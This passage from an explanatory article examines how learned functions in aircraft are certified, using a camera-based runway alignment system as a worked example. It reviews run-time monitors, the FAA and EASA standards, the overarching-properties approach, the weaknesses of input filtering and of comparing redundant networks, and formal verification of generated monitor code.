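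According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network received no relief for being a small part of a larger system. The case is weak evidence about run-time assurance because little relief is possible at level D, and the safeguard was a pilot evaluating a suggested altitude rather than a program that takes over the controls. No comparable public case shows the FAA deciding how much credit to give a monitor at level A or B.

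No known FAA notice accepts F3269 as a means of compliance, either. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA accepted another ASTM standard, F3264-24, for small airplanes, but that does not by itself settle the status of F3269. An FAA employee co-wrote Nagarajan and colleagues' paper on the revision of F3269, but staff can help write a standard without committing the agency to it. The FAA could have accepted F3269 for a single project through an issue paper, without a general notice.

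*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It recommends more research on real-time monitoring, along with new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which suggests that the project team did not consider existing standards and processes sufficient.

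The table shows where the main documents stood in autumn 2026.

| Document | Treatment of a learned function | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | A monitor and recovery function can be an alternative to assuring it | Active standard; no known general acceptance by the FAA |
| ARP4754A (2010) | An independent monitor can lower its level, to C at the lowest if failure would be catastrophic | Replaced by ARP4754B |
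| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Assure the learning, then reduce the remaining risk | Published in March 2024; not definitive guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Proposed; comments closed in August 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025; second proposal still to come |
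| ED-324/ARP6983 | Assure frozen, supervised models up to level C | Draft; due at the end of 2026 |

### Overarching properties

A third route avoids both the conventional software objectives and a fixed list of new ones for learning. The applicant instead argues that the product has three general qualities, known as the overarching properties:

- **Intent.** The written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people actually want from it.
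- **Correctness.** The product does what that description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The properties are attractive for neural networks because the applicant can use any evidence that supports the claims, without having to trace each weight to a requirement or measure structural coverage. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. The report comes from the General Electric companies and was sponsored by the FAA, but it does not constitute FAA policy.

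The team had already tried the method on a level D function, whose failure would have minor consequences. For a harder test, they invented a system that keeps an airplane aligned with the runway after touchdown, for example if the pilot is incapacitated. They assigned it level A because a failure could be catastrophic even if a human is there to override it.

The airplane has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own input filter and neural network. The filter blocks images that are unlike the training data. The network uses each image that passes to estimate how far the airplane is to one side of the centreline and the angle between its nose and the line. The flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates into steering instructions for the autopilot.

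The network is tiny by current standards. A program crops each image and reduces it to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values, and the network turns these 128 numbers into the two estimates. Paul and colleagues took the network from earlier researchers, who had trained it on about 179,000 flight simulator images of a single runway. About a quarter of the images showed the runway at night, and the rest showed it in the morning, in the afternoon or under overcast skies.

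For Intent, the applicant must show, among other things, that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data suit the operating conditions. For Correctness, a separate qualification activity must test the network, and then the version on the aircraft's computer, with data the developers have not used, so that they cannot tune the network to the test data.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the requirements do not call for. Instead of searching for those parts, Paul and colleagues list failure conditions, meaning the ways the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect. Each one needs a requirement that addresses it, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. An ordinary mistake by the network counts as a failure condition even when the network performs as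 well as expected.

Run-time protection therefore supports the Innocuity part of the argument. A check outside the network can handle errors that the network's developers cannot rule out. But Intent and Correctness still require evidence about the network, so the method does not allow an unassured network. Paul and colleagues describe their approach as primarily a design-time technique.

### What the input filter lets through

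The test results show why an outside check is necessary. The table gives the network's squared error on new images, summed over its two outputs.

| Test images | Error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The night figure is about four to six times the others, so Paul and colleagues overstate the difference when they call it "an order worse". Because the figures are squared errors, the typical error at night is only a little more than twice as large, though a pilot would still want to know about it when using a runway at night.

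The filter would probably not help. It is meant to block images that differ from the training data, which included about 45,000 night images. It should therefore let normal night images through to the network, even though the network is least accurate at night. A stricter filter could block all night images, but then the system would not work at night.

The filter also cannot detect a wrong answer to a familiar image in daylight, as Paul and colleagues acknowledge, because the component has no information beyond its training data with which to check a new answer. The flight management system therefore has to find the error by comparing the three networks. If all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the system must report that it cannot determine the airplane's position.

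Comparing the three networks' outputs reveals an error only if the outputs differ. It would miss an error in which all three networks mistake a row of edge lights for the centreline and report nearly the same wrong distance. Networks with similar training are likely to share such mistakes, and darkness affects all three cameras at once. If "all three disagree" means that no two outputs agree, the check would also miss an error shared by two networks, which would then outvote the third.

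The delay before the announcement also matters. Paul and colleagues do not give the length of a cycle, but at ten cycles a second, an airplane rolling at 50 metres a second with its nose three degrees off the line would move 2.6 metres sideways during the delay.

The announcement is not a recovery either, because Paul and colleagues classify both misleading position data and its complete loss as catastrophic. When the filter blocks every image, or the comparison finds a disagreement, the system moves from one catastrophic condition to the other unless something else can steer the airplane. A pilot on board might be able to. For the version without a pilot, an F3269 designer would have to add an assured recovery function, such as braking while holding a straight course with motion sensors, and show that it works from wherever the airplane is at the time.

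Other parts of the safety case are also incomplete. The sample requirements set no limit on the permitted error, so there is no way to tell whether 15.7 is acceptable. All the images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the views from the nose and the left wing were not tested. Paul and colleagues use the three cameras as a simple example of redundancy, and they leave open how to define an abnormal image well enough to build the filter. Their report is best read as a worked example of how to structure a safety argument, without the evidence needed to support it.

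### Verifying the monitor itself

All these routes need an assured monitor or a similar check. Its code is ordinary software, so developers can take it through DO-178C. They can also avoid some mistakes by specifying only what the monitor should check and using a program to generate the code.

RTLola is a specification language for this purpose, developed by researchers in Saarbrücken and tried on drones by the German Aerospace Center. NASA's Copilot works in a similar way. In both, the engineer describes streams, which are sequences of values that gain a new entry with each sensor reading. A monitor for the parcel drone's 120-metre ceiling could consist of four lines, written here in ordinary words:

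- height = the altimeter reading, in metres
- climb rate = (height − previous height) ÷ time between readings
- predicted height = height + 2 seconds × climb rate
- alarm when predicted height is 118 metres or more

If the drone is at 108 metres and climbing at five metres a second, its predicted height is 118 metres and the monitor raises the alarm. If it were climbing at one metre a second, the predicted height would be 110 metres and the network would keep control. A reviewer can check these lines against the drone's requirements in a few minutes. The equivalent program in C, a language common in flight software, is longer because it also has to store the previous height, handle the first reading (which has no predecessor) and update everything in the right order.

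A generator can also analyse the specification before the flight. The four lines need only one earlier reading at any time, so the monitor's memory use is fixed. A rule that compared each reading with every earlier one would need more memory as the flight went on, so it could pass every short test and still fail after an hour in the air. RTLola's tools calculate memory limits in advance, so the engineer can reject such a rule.

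The generator may contain a mistake. For example, it might produce code that subtracts the current height from itself instead of using the previous height. The climb rate would then always be zero, and the monitor would not raise the alarm until the drone reached 118 metres. Developers can guard against this by qualifying the generator, which means assuring the whole tool for every specification it might process, or by checking each program it produces.

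Researchers working on Copilot have automated the second option with a tool that tries to prove that a generated monitor matches its specification. The proof has two main steps:

1. Show that the specification and the program start in matching states. Before the first reading, each value stored by the program has to equal the corresponding value in the specification.
2. Assume that the two match at some moment and that both receive the same new reading. Show that they raise the same alarms and still match afterwards.

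If both steps succeed, the program matches the specification after the first reading, therefore after the second, and so on for a flight of any length. The tool treats the reading as an unknown rather than trying individual heights, and a solver looks for any value that would make the results differ. In the faulty program above, the solver would immediately find that a stored height of 100 metres and a new reading of 105 give a climb rate in the specification but none in the program.

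A proof that the monitor meets its specification is much stronger evidence than testing can provide, and it is possible because the monitor is small and the specification is exact. Nobody can do the same for a network that finds runways, because there is no short, exact description of a runway to check the network against. Developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, which has to be redone only when the monitor changes.

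The guarantee covers only the match between two descriptions. The tool checks an intermediate form of the program, so developers still have to trust the proof tool and the final translation into machine instructions. They also have to show by other means that the processor runs the monitor on time and that the altimeter is accurate.

Above all, the specification may be wrong. Suppose an engineer writes the limit as 387, which is 118 metres converted to feet, but the altimeter reports metres. The generated program would match the specification and let the drone climb past 120 metres without an alarm. Running the specification on recorded flights would expose an error that large, but would be less likely to expose a limit that is wrong only in a rare emergency. The monitor that blanked the pilots' displays on American Airlines Flight 903 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as false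 data, and a proof that its code implemented that rule would have succeeded even though the rule was wrong.
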